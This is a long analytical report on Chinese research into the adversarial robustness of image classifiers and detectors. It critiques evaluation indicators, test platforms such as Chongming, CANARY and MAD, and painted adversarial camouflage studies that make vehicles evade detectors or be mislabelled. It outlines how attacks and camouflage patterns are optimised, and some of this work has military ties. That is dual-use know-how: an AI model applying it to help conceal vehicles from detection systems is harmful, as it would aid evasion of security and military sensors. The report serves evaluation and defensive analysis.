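| Wrong answers under attack, all images | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct images only | 45 / 90 | 50% |

The 55% includes ten images that the model got wrong before anyone attacked it, so it overstates what the attacker achieved.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model gets 60 of 100 images right without an attack and 42 under attack. It scores 42% on all images, below the first model's 45%, but it keeps 70% of its initially correct answers, against the first model's 50%. The first model is still the better choice because it gives more correct answers with or without an attack. Readers can't compare models using a report that doesn't state its denominator, and the denominator varies even within the review.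 For one of the curves, the tester calculates the size of the change only for images that the model initially got right.

The confidence indicators have a similar problem. One of them averages the model's confidence in the correct class, but only over the attacked images that it still gets right:

average confidence = (1/n) Σ P(F(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ)

The small n is the number of failed attacks. A model that withstands only 2 attacks in 100, with 95% confidence both times, scores 0.95, while one that withstands 80 with 70% confidence scores 0.70. Because the far weaker model gets the higher score, the indicator is misleading unless it is read alongside robust accuracy.

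Li and colleagues also include curves that plot results against the perturbation budget. One method, the piecewise sampling curve, reduces the curve to a single number. The tester divides a range of budgets into perhaps 10 or 20 points, finds the best attack success rate at each, fits a smooth curve and calculates the area under it. In an example from the review, four attacks target a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The one-step attack FGSM has the smallest area, so the network is most robust to it.

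The area under a curve is easy to compare across models but doesn't show where the curves cross. Suppose that at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 an attack succeeds against model A 0%, 10%, 70% and 100% of the time, and against model B 0%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If straight lines join the points, the area is 130 for A and 140 for B, which makes A look slightly more robust. But at the largest budget, B withstands one attack in five and A withstands none. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes a related measure based on both the size of the change and the model's remaining confidence in its original answer. This measure captures more information about each image but is still a single number.

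### Measurements inside the network

A second group of indicators looks at the model's internal workings. Neuron sensitivity measures how much an attack disturbs what a neuron passes on:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ (1/d) ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖₁

Here f(x) is the neuron's output, a list of d numbers, and the double bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute differences. If the output changes from (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6), the differences add up to 1.0, and dividing by four gives 0.25. A lower average means the attack disturbs the neuron less. The measure can help a designer find where in the network the damage begins, but a disturbed neuron doesn't necessarily change the final answer.

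Empirical boundary distance comes closer to the smallest perturbation. The tester moves each image in several directions, all at right angles to one another, until the model changes its answer. The indicator is the shortest of these distances for each image, averaged over all images. However, the nearest boundary may lie in a direction the tester didn't try. For example, suppose the model changes its answer on a 28 × 28 pixel digit image once the changes to all 784 pixels add up to 1. Changing one pixel at a time gives a distance of 1, while changing all of them together gives a straight-line distance of 1/√784, or about 0.036, which is 28 times shorter. A later paper, *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), criticizes measures based on the decision boundary for low accuracy and proposes one based on statistical features of the model instead.

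CLEVER estimates the lower bound without running an attack. Suppose the model's score for the correct class is 2 points above its score for a rival class, and near the image that gap shrinks by at most 4 points per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can make the model choose the rival. The maximum rate is hard to find, so CLEVER measures the rate at randomly chosen points near the image and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that people use to predict rare floods from a limited record.

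If the sample misses a steep spot, the estimated bound will be too high. The original paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), reports cases in which the CLEVER score was larger than a change an attack had already found, so the score was not a true lower bound. The differences were fairly small.

Goodfellow's objection is more serious. Rounding can distort CLEVER's score, just as JPEG compression interferes with attacks that follow the gradient. If a model rounds its inputs to 255 levels, CLEVER measures a slope of zero at nearly every point it samples and gives the model a high robustness score. Ordinary numerical errors can have the same effect, and the user gets no warning.

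Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by combining CLEVER with BPDA, the smooth-approximation technique that ARES also uses. They demonstrated the combination on a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet. It handles the rounding example because the tester knows the rounding is there. It helps less with an accidental numerical fault that nobody has noticed, which was the part of Goodfellow's objection that mattered most for routine testing.

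Li and colleagues present CLEVER as suitable for any model and don't cite Goodfellow's objection. They also say the later "second-order" version handles steps that have no usable gradient. But Weng and colleagues describe two separate extensions. One is a new guarantee for functions that can be differentiated twice, and the other uses BPDA for input steps without a usable gradient. A tester who relied on the review might use the second-order score and wrongly believe it had solved the rounding problem.

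CROWN can prove that no attack within a given budget will succeed. It encloses each neuron's response between simpler functions, then carries these limits through the network to find how far the final scores could move. The proof holds if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case. According to Li and colleagues, CROWN raised the certified bounds of an earlier method by 26% and could handle more kinds of neuron. It took about a minute on one processor core for models with more than 10,000 neurons. The limits grow looser as they pass through the layers, so a model may be safer than CROWN can prove. Song and colleagues note that such analytical methods are still hard to apply to large, complex models.

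### Coverage and visibility of the test data

Li and colleagues' third group describes the test images. Neuron coverage comes from software engineering, where a test that never runs a line of code can't reveal a fault in it. The corresponding figure for a network is

coverage = neurons that the test activates / all neurons

A neuron counts as active if its output passes a chosen threshold. A test that activates 620 of 1,000 neurons has 62% coverage.

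This simple version couldn't distinguish clean images from attacked ones, so researchers introduced finer measures. The researchers record the normal range of each neuron's output and divide it into sections. One measure counts how many sections the test reaches, a second counts outputs above or below the normal range, and a third counts only those above it. Adversarial examples should produce more outputs outside the normal range.

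Coverage has proved a poor measure of robustness. Li and colleagues cited two studies from 2020 that found raising coverage does little to make a model more robust. They still used coverage to check how thorough a test was, arguing that a more thorough test gives a more credible result. *NCCR* (2025) also treats ordinary neuron coverage as an inaccurate measure of robustness, because images of different classes naturally activate different shares of the network. It proposes measuring the change in coverage instead. Coverage has limited value even as a check on the test, because a tester could activate most of a network with ordinary photographs and never try a strong attack.

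The visibility indicators check whether an altered image still looks like the original. Average distortion divides the size of the change by the size of the image:

distortion = (1/N) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ / ‖xᵢ‖ₚ

The p stands for the chosen distance measure, such as L2 or L∞. Other indicators compare the structure of the two images, or give more weight to changes in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily. They guard against counting a test as a success when the tester has altered the picture so much that a person couldn't recognize it either. Several of these indicators, and some of the model-structure indicators, come from a framework of 23 measures by Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) at Beihang University.

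### Star ratings and rules for a valid test

Li and colleagues rate each indicator from one to four stars for its relevance to adversarial robustness:

| Stars | What the rating means | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Reflects robustness from an overall or internal view | 14 | Average confidence, area under a curve, neuron sensitivity, CROWN |
| Three | Relevant, but too narrow to use alone | 8 | Robust accuracy, boundary distance, CLEVER |
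| Two | Doesn't strictly measure resistance to attack | 6 | Resistance to blur, compression and natural noise |
| One | Doesn't measure robustness, but helps to check the test | 7 | Clean accuracy, neuron coverage, visibility |

The team assigned the stars by judging what each indicator means, without testing how well it predicts a model's performance under new attacks, and the ratings reflect this. Average confidence gets four stars and robust accuracy three, although the confidence score can favor a model that fails 98 times in 100. CROWN and second-order CLEVER both get four stars, although CROWN gives a proof and CLEVER gives an estimate.

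Testers may still need an indicator that has a low rating. Li and colleagues suggest a combination that includes clean accuracy (one star), average confidence (four stars), the area under the sampling curve (four stars) and boundary distance (three stars).

Noise tolerance, a two-star indicator, is the model's confidence in the wrong class produced by the attack minus its confidence in the next most likely class. Two sources interpret it in opposite directions. In MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, the documentation for a Huawei testing tool, a higher value means a more successful attack. Li and colleagues take a lower average to mean a less robust model, because the model confuses several classes. A buyer who compared scores without checking how to interpret them could prefer the wrong model.

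The review also gives three rules for a valid test, which it draws from an earlier guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues:

- Choose attacks that suit the model and vary their settings. An attack designed for one kind of model may fail against another for reasons unrelated to robustness, and the default settings may be too weak.
- Report clean accuracy, and make sure that it remains good. A model that calls every image a truck never changes its answer under attack, but it is useless.
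- Choose between worst-case and average results according to the need. An average should come with its variance, so that a reader can tell whether the result is stable.

Applying the first rule would have exposed the inflated scores in the Tsinghua tests, where some defenses did well against one attack and very badly against another. The second rule is harder to apply strictly. Li and colleagues say that designers shouldn't give up clean accuracy for robustness, but adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy to some degree. A practical rule would state how much loss is acceptable for a given use. The review sets no such limit and no minimum robustness score, so a military buyer can't use it to decide which models to accept.

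The third rule is the most directly relevant to weapons. Suppose a model has 70%, 70% and 40% robust accuracy against three attacks. Its average is 60%, but an opponent who can choose the attack will choose the third and reduce accuracy to 40%.

### Beyond image classification

An indicator that predicts robustness without an attack would save a great deal of computation, but researchers usually check new indicators against attack results. Song and colleagues use the attack success rate as the gold standard for checking theirs. This is reasonable, since there is no better reference, but any weakness in the attacks then carries over to the new score.

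Most of the evidence for the indicators also comes from small images. Li and colleagues count 22 indicators that researchers have tried on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, and 16 on handwritten digits, but only 10 on ImageNet's larger photographs. The review includes no military images.

Classification is also an easier setting than object detection, where an attacker may want the model to miss a real vehicle or report one that isn't there. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors and gives the same weight to a missed tank as to a truck mistaken for a bus. The visibility indicators may be irrelevant if the attack is paint on a vehicle. The review also excludes attacks that corrupt the training data, so a model could score well on every indicator and still contain a fault that an opponent planted that way.

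Li and colleagues recognize part of this gap. They call for tests in which the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model and combines crafted changes with natural noise, or uses several attack methods at once. They also want one indicator, or a small set, to cover all the important factors. In a separate Chinese review, *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) still find that evaluation systems lack realistic scenarios and that researchers pay too little attention to the resilience of large models.

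Three members of the NUDT team later helped to develop a new indicator, described in *Adversarial robustness evaluation based on classification confidence-based confusion matrix* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of which classes a model mistakes for which, and takes the model's confidence into account. The researchers tested five kinds of classifier with three attacks on eight general-purpose datasets, including records of cancer patients, spam e-mails and wines. The data are tables of measurements, so the work extends the team's approach beyond images but not to military sensors.

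The results also show how much an indicator depends on the attack. In one series of tests, the new score, which is higher when an attack does more damage, rose from 0.203 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 to 0.731 at a budget of 0.75. On the cancer data, PGD did slightly less damage to a neural network (0.385) than to logistic regression, a simpler statistical model (0.413). DeepFool reversed the order, with scores of 0.981 for the neural network and 0.393 for logistic regression. A tester would have to decide which attacks matter before using the score to judge which classifier was more robust.

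Other work from the university is more openly military. *面向作战的体系韧性评估方法研究综述及展望* (Yang Kewei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to evaluate the resilience of combat systems that work together, meaning the ability of a whole force to keep functioning. This is a different problem from whether an image model withstands altered inputs. *深度卷积神经网络图像识别模型对抗鲁棒性技术综述* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a review from another part of the university that includes radar images, lists the military among the fields where adversarial examples endanger the use of image recognition.

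Lu, Huang and Peng (2024), in *军事智能数据安全问题*, analyze adversarial attacks as a threat to the data that military AI depends on. They work at the university's test and training base in Xi'an and its College of Electronic Science. The 2022 review came from a different college. Their article is clear evidence that NUDT researchers regard such attacks as a military problem, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the university has used the 35 indicators to test a weapon.

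## Test platforms from Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology and Harbin Institute of Technology

Several indicators in the NUDT review come from the Beihang framework, which came with software to calculate them. Beijing Institute of Technology and Harbin Institute of Technology have also built test platforms. All three universities are among the Seven Sons, but the platforms test models on ordinary public data. Beihang's Chongming combines many kinds of test, Beijing Institute of Technology's CANARY turns test results into a single score, and Harbin Institute of Technology's MAD measures how quickly a defense can adapt to an unfamiliar attack.

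### Chongming, from model to report

Liu Xianglong and his students at Beihang's DIG laboratory developed Chongming (重明), also called AISafety, with support from the national "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" major project. The platform's documentation, DIG's *AISafety* (2020), covers attacks, defenses, evaluation methods and models. The project's planned demonstrations were in image classification, speech recognition and sentiment analysis of text. DIG also wanted tools that trace how a model reaches a decision and locate its faults.

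Chongming's developers say it includes more than 20 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of noise, more than 60 vision models and more than 30 language models. It also has a 3D simulation environment. Because it tests models against both attacks and ordinary noise, a claim that a model "passed Chongming" would mean little without the name of the test.

The public code shows how a test works. Numbda's *AI-Testing*, a library that a Tsinghua group hosts, gives instructions for image models:

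1. The user trains a model elsewhere, because the library supplies only test images, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
2. The user gives the program the model's location and chooses an attack and an indicator.
3. The program attacks the model, calculates the indicator and saves the result in a folder.

The full Chongming platform handles the whole process in one place and generates a report that explains the results.

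The example in the instructions tests a small network with the one-step attack FGSM and reports average distortion, the size of the change relative to the image. But FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same fixed amount, so a fragile model and a robust one could get almost the same figure. The user would also need robust accuracy to learn whether the attack worked.

Even the accuracy figures can be misread. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the platform, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of altered images that the model gets wrong under white-box attack but the share it gets right under black-box attack, so a score of 80% would be bad in the first case and good in the second. The paper's main finding, that some defenses did well on simple measures such as accuracy but poorly on stricter ones, supports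 using several indicators.

### The copy at Tsinghua

AI-Testing is almost certainly part of the Chongming project or a version of its code. Numbda calls the library the "Chongming open-source project" in its instructions for both image and speech tests. The library covers the same three kinds of data, and both groups have shared code through OpenI, a Chinese open-source community. It is less clear how they divided the work, because DIG's documentation lists only Beihang members and Numbda's instructions don't describe a role for Beihang.

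The library's speech test runs five attacks on Deep Speech, a speech-recognition model. Numbda's list of them includes FGSM, PGD and a version of C&W designed to make the changes hard to hear. The text module includes a Chinese example of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's output changes. In Numbda's sample settings, the attack considers up to 30 replacements and rejects those too different in meaning from the original. The example's model and dataset names refer to Dianping and JD, two Chinese consumer sites, so the test probably concerns customer reviews.

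### National defense in Chongming's documentation

DIG lists national defense security (国防安全), public security and finance as fields in which AI has made great progress and come into wide use. The passage is part of the argument for testing AI and does not describe a military customer or a test on military equipment.

The affiliations of Guo and colleagues include Beihang's Institute of Unmanned System, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the National Key Laboratory for Complex Systems Simulation. The laboratory's name sounds military but doesn't identify who runs it. Some of the platform's developers also studied painted camouflage that deceives vehicle detectors, which has a more obvious military use than the platform's standard image tests.

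Chongming's known uses are industrial. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's platform for testing AI algorithms includes it, and the developers say they have evaluated systems from 15 leading AI companies.

### CANARY's exam for attacks and models

In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) present a platform designed to compare models fairly when attacks differ in difficulty. It has 26 indicators in four groups: ordinary model ability, attack effect, attack cost and defense effect. The library described in the paper contains 30 attacks, ten defenses and 18 models.

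The main experiment tested 15 ImageNet models against 20 distinct attacks. The abstract reports 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks, but four transfer attacks count in both groups.

Before scoring an attack, CANARY searches for a suitable perturbation budget. It raises the budget until the attack stops fooling many more images, then lowers it as far as it can without losing much success. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change run to completion instead. This lets each attack perform near its best, but two attacks' success rates may reflect very different amounts of change. FGSM fooled the models on 79.1% of images with changes of up to 16 brightness steps, while its iterative version, BIM, reached 96.9% with changes of only one brightness step.

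To combine the indicators, CANARY uses item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. If a is 1, a student whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one whose ability is one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. Withstanding a hard attack can therefore count for more than withstanding an easy one.

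CANARY treats the models as students and the attacks as questions, and then reverses the roles to score the attacks. It estimates the unknown values by repeated random sampling, accepting or rejecting each proposed value and discarding the early ones. The table gives some of the results for models, with scores from 0 (lowest of the 15) to 1 (highest):

| Model | Clean accuracy | Fooled, white-box | Fooled, black-box | Score, white-box | Score, black-box |
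|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.0% | 82.1% | 32.9% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Inception V3 | 79.1% | 90.3% | 39.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Vision Transformer | 73.9% | 86.8% | 50.7% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.0% | 91.6% | 37.8% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV3 | 71.7% | 97.0% | 53.5% | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| SqueezeNet | 54.8% | 98.4% | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

EfficientNetV2 and Inception V3 ranked highest, and SqueezeNet and MobileNetV3 were among the weakest. The scores are relative, so EfficientNetV2 received a perfect white-box score even though the attacks fooled it 82.1% of the time. The 15 models appear to be standard versions without adversarial training, so the ranking only compares how fragile ordinary models are and doesn't establish that any of them is safe to use against an opponent.

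The scores also depend on factors other than how often the attacks fooled each model. Inception V3 scored higher than the Vision Transformer under white-box attack even though it was fooled more often, likely in part because the attacks on it needed somewhat larger changes to the images. A buyer who cares only about wrong answers might prefer the Vision Transformer in that comparison.

Two assumptions of item response theory fit these tests poorly. The first is that one underlying ability explains all the results, but the Vision Transformer ranked third of 15 against white-box attacks and eleventh against black-box ones. Separate scores for the two settings help, though there may be several kinds of ability within each. The second is that answers to different questions are independent once ability is known, but BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, and Sun and colleagues report almost identical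 results for them (96.9% and 96.4%). Including both may give that type of attack too much influence.

In transfer tests that allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps per pixel, MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that ARES calls MIM, always fooled the model used to create the altered images but fooled other models only 39.1% of the time. VMI-FGSM, a version that also uses gradients from around the image to steady its direction, fooled other models 62.1% of the time. Testing only the older attack would have underestimated the danger from an attacker without access to the target model.

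### MAD's test of quick adaptation

Harbin's MAD (Meta Adversarial Defense) tests whether a model can learn to resist a new attack from a few examples. For the first version, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (*MAD*, 2023) used 30 attacks to alter handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. They aimed every attack at an undefended ResNet-18, a common image network, and kept only the images that fooled it. After dropping attacks that produced too few usable examples, they had 22 attacks for the digits and 29 for CIFAR-10. They then reserved some attacks as "new" attacks for the final test.

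Several of the thirty attacks are closely related to PGD, and two are the same method with different image-resizing settings, so the set contains fewer than thirty distinct methods. A defense trained against one attack may easily resist others closely related to it.

The team also developed a defense for others to compare theirs with, Meta-AT. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it tries to produce a model that quickly learns to resist new attacks. Each practice round has two steps:

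θ′ = θ − β ∇L(θ, S)

θ ← θ − (λ/e) Σ ∇L(θ′, Q)

In the first step, a copy of the model with parameters θ learns from S, a small set of clean images and images altered by five attacks. The second step tests the copy on Q, a set of different images altered by one of those attacks, and uses its errors to adjust the original model. L is the loss, β and λ set the size of the updates, and e is the number of practice rounds, 100 by default. Repeating these steps makes the original model a better starting point for learning from a few examples.

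In the final test, the model first learns from one altered image per class for each new attack, ten images in all. It then faces other images from the same attack. The main measure is how much of the lost accuracy the defense restores:

restored share = (accuracy with defense − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

If an attack cuts accuracy from 95% to 15% and the defense raises it to 75%, the restored share is 60/80, or 75%. The average results on CIFAR-10 were:

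| Defense | Restored, known attacks | Restored, new attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-AT | 90.7% | 73.0% | 88.60% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.8% | 62.7% | 82.75% |
| YOPO | 52.7% | 47.4% | 55.25% |
| ATTA | 11.7% | 10.4% | 10.20% |

YOPO and ATTA are faster forms of adversarial training. ATTA's clean accuracy of 10.20% is about what random guessing among ten classes would give, so the model trained with it had evidently failed to learn in this experiment. Meta-AT's better result than ATTA is therefore only weak evidence of how well Meta-AT works.

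The comparison with ordinary adversarial training is more informative but still uneven, because only Meta-AT learned from a few examples of each new attack before the test. Some of its ten-point lead may come from those examples rather than from a better method of learning. A fairer test would give both models the same ten images.

Peng and colleagues also multiply the restored share by e^(−t), where t is the defense's running time in hours, to reward speed. Against new attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined score calculated from average figures is about 71 for Meta-AT and about 4 for ordinary adversarial training. The time for Meta-AT appears to include only its adaptation to the new attack, not the long training beforehand. The score also depends on the arbitrary choice of hours as the unit. If the same times were expressed in minutes, Meta-AT would score about 21 and ordinary adversarial training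 practically zero.

The main limitation is that the team created the altered images in advance by attacking an undefended network. The defended models faced only transferred attacks, not adaptive ones, so MAD's results can't be compared with white-box robust accuracy. The results are relevant to a defender who has captured examples of an opponent's attack and expects the opponent to keep using it.

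A journal version, *MAD*, appeared in June 2026. It adds a third image set, Tiny-ImageNet (smaller versions of ImageNet photographs), and compares Meta-AT with two more kinds of adversarial training. It gives self-driving cars as an example of systems that need to adapt quickly to unknown attacks.

### Openness, upkeep and outside users

| | Chongming | CANARY | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images, text, speech | Images | Images |
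| Attacks | More than 20, plus 19 kinds of noise | 30 in the paper, 22 in the released package | 30 types, created in advance |
| Openness | Core code is public | Public code under the Apache 2.0 license | Public code and data promised |
| Recent activity | Changes to AI-Testing in late 2023 | Unfinished documentation in September 2025 | New version in June 2026 |
| Named outside users | Industry ministry's platform | None | None |

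Chongming has the widest coverage and the best evidence of practical use, but published counts of its built-in models differ. Its developers report more than 60 for vision alone, while Sun and colleagues list only three, perhaps because they counted an earlier or smaller public version.

CANARY is the easiest platform to inspect and reuse, but its software is less complete than the paper describes. BIT's released package, *Canary SEFI*, supports 22 attacks, two of them listed as untested, and eight defenses, all labeled experimental. The project's website advertises 29 attacks but in September 2025 still described its defense indicators as planned. A user can repeat much of the work on attacks but should be more cautious about the defense tests.

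Researchers at Tsinghua and Beihang built the similarly named *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a general toolkit for evaluating and improving AI safety. It doesn't appear to be a successor to Chongming, which has different authors.

The developers of the three platforms don't name a military user. The National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation funded MAD. The closest military parallel is a study by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), *元微调对抗训练*, in the journal of the PLA's Information Engineering University. They also use meta-learning to defend against several types of attack, combining a model trained against small pixel changes with one trained against mixed attacks. They tested the method on a different benchmark, CARBEN, so the study shows interest in the same problem but not military use of MAD.

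## Painted camouflage as a test of vehicle and aircraft detectors

In the image tests of ARES, CANARY and MAD, the attacker can edit every pixel, but someone who wants to hide a truck can change only the truck and doesn't know where the camera will be. Several Chinese groups have therefore studied adversarial camouflage, a pattern that covers a vehicle and makes a model fail to detect it or give it the wrong label. Unlike ordinary camouflage, the pattern may be obvious to a person. Some of the researchers work at PLA institutions and others at civilian universities. Most take their examples from self-driving cars or traffic surveillance.

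### From a simulated vehicle to a scale model

A flat patch designed on ordinary photographs loses much of its effect when the camera moves around the object. Camouflage researchers avoid this by developing the pattern on a three-dimensional model. In each round, a program:

1. wraps the current pattern around the model vehicle;
2. draws the vehicle from a new angle and distance, and places it in a scene;
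3. gives the picture to a detector;
4. adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's score for the vehicle.

Over many rounds, the program searches for the pattern that gives the lowest average score across all the viewing conditions. The patch attack in Tsinghua's REIN-EAD work also optimizes an average over camera positions, but here the pattern covers a curved object. The fourth step requires a drawing program that can trace the detector's score back to each part of the pattern. Ordinary simulators can't do this, so recent studies use a neural renderer. Many still take their backgrounds and test images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

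The researchers then test the finished pattern on new simulated images and usually on photographs of a toy car or scale model. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and researchers usually count a detection as correct only if that box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 square units share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43, so the test records a miss even though an operator would still see a box on the vehicle.

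Some papers report the share of images with a correct detection. Others report average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of vehicles the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A lower figure on either measure means the camouflage worked better.

### A jeep that becomes a tractor

The study with the most direct military affiliation is *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2024), which presents Adv-Camou. The lead author teaches at the Zhenjiang campus of the Army Military Transportation University, and the corresponding author is a professor at the Army Engineering University. The National Natural Science Foundation funded the work.

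Adv-Camou attacks classifiers, not detectors. Its attacks are targeted, meaning that the model must classify a jeep as a chosen wrong class, such as a tractor or a traffic light. Duan and colleagues chose this harder task because ImageNet has many similar classes of car, so an untargeted attack could succeed just because the model confused one kind of car with another. Simulated pictures also differ from the models' training photographs, which can cause mistakes unrelated to the pattern.

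The team developed each pattern against four classifiers, then tested it on one of these and on three that it had not used. Each pattern appeared in 240 images of a simulated city, half of them bright and half dark. The models recognized the unpainted jeep every time. The table shows how often they gave the painted one the chosen wrong label:

| Model | Used to develop the pattern? | Tractor, bright | Tractor, dark | Traffic light, bright | Traffic light, dark |
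|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 89.2% | 75.0% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | No | 71.7% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Xception-71 | No | 49.2% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 58.3% |
| NASNet | No | 86.7% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 39.2% |

Adv-Camou succeeded 44.9% of the time on average, against 19.1% for the better of two targeted methods that cover the jeep with separate patches. The lead of "more than 25%" reported in the paper is therefore in percentage points. Adv-Camou succeeded more than twice as often as the better patch method. The gap is about as large without Inception-v3 in the average.

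Success on the jeep depended heavily on the chosen label, averaging 62% for tractor and 28% for traffic light. Duan and colleagues suggest that the jeep's wheels make it resemble a tractor. On a shipping container and a drum, which have no wheels, the traffic-light attack succeeded 56% and 58% of the time, while the tractor attack fell to 40% on the container but only to 60% on the drum. The attack is therefore easier when the object already has something in common with the wrong label, so the 62% success rate for getting a jeep labeled as a tractor gives little idea of how often a tank could be labeled as a bus.

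The figures from Duan and colleagues don't establish their further claim that Adv-Camou outperforms Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), an untargeted method from Beihang. DAS caused a wrong answer in 47.1% of cases on average, while Adv-Camou caused the chosen wrong answer in 44.9%. Causing a chosen wrong answer is harder, so a fair comparison would count all of Adv-Camou's wrong answers, not only the chosen ones.

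The team sent 100 images of the jeep with the tractor pattern to a commercial system, the American company Clarifai's general image classifier. It labeled 42 of them as a tractor with high confidence. This is good evidence of transfer, since the team had no access to the model. But Clarifai's scores don't add up to 1, so one image can get high scores for several labels, and a high score for "tractor" doesn't mean the system no longer recognized a car. The team also reports no result for the unpainted jeep.

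For the physical test, the team 3D-printed a model vehicle with the tractor pattern, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. In five videos under different light, Inception-v3 classified it as a tractor in 58% to 72% of the frames, or about 66% overall. This is a white-box result, because Inception-v3 is one of the four models the team used to develop the pattern. The test again had no unpainted vehicle for comparison. The videos have more than 2,100 frames, but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence amounts to five trials with a single object.

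### Part of the car or all of it

Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang, which developed the Chongming platform, also developed DAS. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that different models rely on similar parts of an image. Their pattern draws a model's attention away from the car, which should help the attack work on other models. It also keeps the shapes of an ordinary painted picture, so people are less likely to find it suspicious. In a survey of 106 people, 60.4% judged it natural, compared with 43.4% for the best rival.

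While DAS covers only parts of the car, *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) covers the whole body except for parts such as windows, tires and lights, so that some of the pattern stays visible from every side. The lead author is at Zhejiang University, and the other seven are at the Defense Innovation Institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The grants they acknowledge are civilian.

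The FCA team tested both methods on the same simulated images and on its own photographs of a toy car. The table gives the share of images in which each detector correctly found the car. The simulated figures for DAS are the Beihang group's published results.

| Detector | Simulated: unpainted | DAS | FCA | Toy: unpainted | DAS | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 32.1% | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
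| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 62.1% | 34.0% | 88.9% | 65.3% | 24.3% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 65.8% | 28.7% | 78.5% | 52.1% | 29.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 70.2% | 30.8% | 96.5% | 68.1% | 29.2% |

Greater coverage explains part of FCA's lead. When the team extended DAS to the whole car, average detection in simulation fell from 68% to 53%, but FCA reduced it to 31%. The remaining difference probably comes from what each method optimizes, since FCA directly attacks the detector's predicted box, label, and confidence that an object is there.

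FCA reduced YOLOv5's accuracy by 60 percentage points in simulation, the largest drop of any detector, but by 35 points on the toy car, the smallest drop. Under DAS, YOLOv5's detection rate stayed at 100% in the photographs from FCA's test and fell only to 92.4% in those from Beihang's own. A buyer relying only on the simulated results could have rejected the detector that did best on a physical object.

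In FCA's distance test against YOLOv5, the attack succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time at a simulated distance of 10 units, depending on the direction. At 20 units it succeeded every time from almost every direction. These perfect scores may come from a small number of images, because the success rate counts only cars that the detector found before the team painted them, and distant cars are hard to detect anyway. The scores therefore don't necessarily show that the attack improves with distance.

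### Random paint and changing weather

Any unusual paint may cause a detector trained on ordinary cars to make mistakes, so testers need to compare an optimized pattern with a random one to measure how much the optimization adds. *RAUCA* (2024), by Zhou, Lyu and colleagues at the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, includes this comparison. They acknowledge only civilian funders.

RAUCA's main innovation is to include light and weather while developing the pattern. The team simulated 16 combinations of sun height and fog, and added a network that reproduces their effects on the surface of the car. It then compared its pattern with DAS, FCA and two other methods, DTA and ACTIVE. The simulated column averages the scores of six detectors. The last column gives the scores of one detector, YOLOv3, on scale models:

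| Pattern | Simulated images | Scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 0.785 | 0.770 |
| Random | 0.666 | Not tested |
| DAS | 0.725 | 0.756 |
| FCA | 0.639 | 0.493 |
| DTA | 0.521 | 0.339 |
| ACTIVE | 0.487 | 0.231 |
| RAUCA | 0.407 | 0.195 |

Random paint did better than DAS against all six detectors and nearly as well as FCA. It also produced a drop almost a third as large as RAUCA's. A paper that compares its pattern only with a normally painted car, as the DAS and FCA papers do when they give a baseline, may credit the optimization with an effect that random paint would also have.

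The comparison favors RAUCA in one respect, because the test used the same weather conditions the team had used to develop its pattern. But the pattern did just as well in 16 new weather conditions, with an average score of 0.403. The weaker results for DAS and FCA are also some evidence that patterns developed without weather don't work well in it, though a rival team ran the test.

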